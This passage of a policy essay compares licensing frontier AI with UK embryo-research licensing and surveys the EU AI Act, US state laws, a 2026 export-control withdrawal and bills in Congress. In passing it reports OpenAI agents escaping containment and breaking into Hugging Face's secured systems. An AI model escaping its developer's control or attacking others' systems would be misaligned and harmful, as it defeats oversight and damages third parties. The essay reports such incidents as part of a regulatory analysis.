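These cases count against the view that no company will ever give up speed for safety. But most of the work stopped for only days or weeks, and OpenAI had its own reasons to fix the faults. Agents that attack other companies bring lawsuits and bad publicity, and a developer that can't contain its models can't safely use them.

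A long pause would be different, because a rival could use the time to catch up. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two developers may both prefer that both slow down, but each does better commercially by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue. The best published models were recently about three months behind the best private ones, so a leader that stopped for three months might lose its advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

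That may be happening already. METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met if the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in its study.

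Reaching the threshold would not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to make its models harder to steal by then and to monitor its own AI development, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Those precautions are useful, but Anthropic has also warned investors that progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Amodei does not want to leave the decision to developers and has called for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

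## Could frontier AI be licensed or banned?

Governments could license frontier AI much as the United Kingdom licenses embryo research, but neither the European Union nor the United States has passed a law requiring such licences. Most of their rules for frontier models require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. But in June 2026 the American government forced one developer to withdraw two models by sending it a letter about export rules. Several bills would give officials explicit power to stop a model, and one would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most kinds of mental work.

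### What a licence would require

British law bans all embryo work without a licence, makes a named person responsible for each project, and enforces these rules through inspections, licence revocation and prosecution.

An AI law of this kind would have to specify what needs a licence. If training runs needed one, the regulator would have to decide before anyone could test the model. A licence for release would allow tests first, but it would not cover accidents inside the company, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Licensing data centres would give the regulator little information about what their owners were computing.

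Revoking a licence would also be less effective for frontier AI than it is for embryo research. A clinic that loses its licence has to stop work, and its embryos stay frozen. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so the regulator would have to decide whether to allow publication beforehand.

### What existing laws do

| | Permission needed first? | Can officials stop a model? | What developers must do |
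|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Yes | Assess and reduce serious risks; notify the European Commission of large models |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | Register; publish a safety plan; report serious incidents |
| Illinois's law, with audits from 2028 | No | No | Undergo independent audits |
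| White House accord, September 2026 | No | No | Nothing binding; six companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

None of these is a licence. The European law comes closest because, since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines. This resembles the regulation of ordinary products, which a company may sell until an authority objects. A developer whose model passes the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks but doesn't have to wait for an answer.

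The European fines are also much larger than the American ones. They can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the same rate.

New York came closer to restricting release. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that made the law more like California's.

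### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in its section on the review authorises mandatory licensing.

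Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. He finds such a requirement plausible for model weights, but is less sure that the law covers using a model over the internet, because export controls have not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export.

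David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

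OpenAI was more cooperative. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, though it said this should not "become the long-term default" (quoted by the risk-analysis firm RANE, 2026). The administration reportedly approved a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the review is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

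Officials reportedly finished the rules for the review in early August but did not publish them. The rules were still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models they covered. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a compute or capability threshold, so that developers at least know when to expect a review.

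The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than a formal one, because a company can hardly dispute a decision made under unpublished rules. The criticism is fair, because the 2026 review has no published provision for deadlines or prompt access to a court, and the American judge who ruled on encryption exports in 1996 objected to a licensing scheme that lacked them. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that no statute authorizes. The June letter may have avoided that problem by relying on existing export law, but Congress did not write that law to judge whether an AI model is safe.

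### Proposals before Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has almost every feature of the British system. It would first pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.

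Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that after the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models, which they could lose, and approval to deploy them. Wilkins (2026) adds in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department would have complete access to companies' data centres. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the British maximum for implanting a cloned embryo.

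The number of licences should be manageable. The median forecast is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, not many more than the number of clinics and research projects that Britain's embryo regulator supervises. However, an AI model is probably much harder to assess than a clinic.

The bill's permanent ban would be harder to apply. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that some current systems already do this. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists more specific criteria in the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured systems. But METR has already found evidence of AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic,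 and OpenAI's agents broke into secured systems when they attacked Hugging Face. Depending on how a court combined the criteria, the ban might cover models that companies are already using.

Other proposals would let developers proceed unless the government intervened:

- Senator Josh Hawley's bill of 2025 would make developers take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The text on congress.wiki forbids anyone who doesn't comply to deploy an advanced system, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to submit to tests, but the published provisions don't say that they must pass them.
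- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from June 2026, would require audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".
- Anthropic's own draft would let only a federal judge in Washington halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The risk would have to be imminent and exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, as Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* describes. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

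These proposals differ mainly in who must prove their case. A British scientist must persuade the regulator that a project is necessary before it begins. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that a disaster was imminent, which is difficult when the evidence comes from tests of uncertain reliability. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours, but developers could pay them. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

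None of these proposals had become law by late November 2026, and the bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Their sponsors can reintroduce them under the new Democratic majorities. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Trump could veto any bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the Sanders bill, but *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the outgoing Congress had struggled to agree on even milder rules.

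### An international halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, were among the signatories. The statement was very short and did not explain how to enforce a ban.

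*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments first build an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and monitoring that countries would need to stop frontier AI together. A halt might follow, and it could last for decades. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and think superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction. They concede that the plan would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits. The paper lists about 400 research questions, many of them about how the plan would work.

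*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the controls that could be used. Governments would limit training compute and perhaps chip production, sellers would check their customers, and a global registry would track chips from factory to data centre. Inspectors would audit the supply chain and review logs of what the chips had computed. Regulators would lower the compute limit whenever developers achieved the same performance with less. The paper also proposes chips that can't exceed a set number of operations, but says this hardware is not ready.

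### How inspectors would detect a breach

Inspectors would start by comparing the chips factories had made with those in declared data centres. A draft agreement that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. At the 30% efficiency assumed earlier, 16 hidden H100s would need almost seven years to reach the limit, so inspectors could ignore very small clusters.

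But a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be hard to enforce if even a small share of chips went missing. Someone with 4,000 missing H100s could reach it in about ten days. Those chips would be only 0.02% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and smugglers have probably taken many times that number into China alone. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be easier to police, because the same chips would need more than two and a half years to reach it. But it would also permit much more capable models, especially as training methods improve.

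Inspectors would also have to check that declared chips did only permitted work. An owner could falsify the logs, so inspectors might need to repeat some computations, which could expose commercial or military secrets. Large hidden sites would be easier to find than small ones, and employees might report them. The most likely undetected breach is therefore a small cluster of chips that were missing from the first inventory.

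### If a major state stays out

An agreement without the United States would achieve little, since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. If China stayed out, the other parties could refuse to sell it chips, memory and chipmaking equipment. But China would keep the chips it already had, and Chinese developers were recently only about six and a half months behind American ones. If American developers halted for a year or more, Chinese developers might take the lead, although they would progress more slowly without new American models to distil.

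A country that feared a rival's AI might threaten to sabotage it instead. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction". Barnett and Scher think it could slow development with little cooperation, but rate the risk of war as high. Each country would also need to be able to see and damage the other's projects, which would be harder if developers moved to smaller or better hidden sites.

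The Sanders bill directs the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. The domestic pause would take effect even without those agreements.

### Does the comparison with cloning hold?

Frontier AI has some of the features that made embryo research easy to license. There are few leading developers, their largest data centres are easy to spot, and a law can specify the size above which a training run needs a licence. These features make licensing practical to administer, but they do much less to make governments want it.

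Frontier AI differs from human cloning most obviously in that companies already earn billions of dollars a month from it, whereas hardly anyone wanted to buy a cloned child. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, argues that a ban would sacrifice medical advances, productivity and lower costs for families. But profit can also make companies obey the law. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments could hardly afford a suspension, any more than a fertility clinic could. That pressure begins only after a law has passed, however, and until then the same companies have good reason to lobby against it.

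Armed forces also want AI, while none is known to have wanted cloned children. A government might therefore exempt its own projects, and rivals would assume that it had. Missile treaties show that states can limit weapons they value, but limits on AI would be harder to verify because satellites can count missile silos but not copies of a model.

A licensing law doesn't need to define in advance the line between safe and dangerous AI, which critics also say nobody can draw. Britain's 14-day rule sets a time limit on embryo research without settling the moral argument, and a compute threshold could similarly determine which projects an expert regulator must examine. The threshold would need regular revision, and the regulator could still make mistakes. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be harder to draft, because a criminal court would need a definition clear enough for developers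 to know when they were breaking the law.

The last objection is that licensing would give too much power to officials and established companies. The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank in Florida, warns that a president who controls releases could extract concessions from developers, including limits on their models' output. The liberal Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving its own party early access to models before an election. Large developers might also welcome rules that newcomers can't afford, and Anthropic's draft gives critics a reason to suspect this. A high threshold reduces the problem for small firms, since few could pay for a training run large enough to need a license, but it doesn't help a well-funded newcomer waiting for approval.

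The danger of political abuse is serious, but rejecting a licensing law would not remove it, because the government shut off two models in June 2026 without such a law. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and quick court appeals. It could also copy the British rule that people who do or fund the regulated research can't form a majority of the regulator's members.
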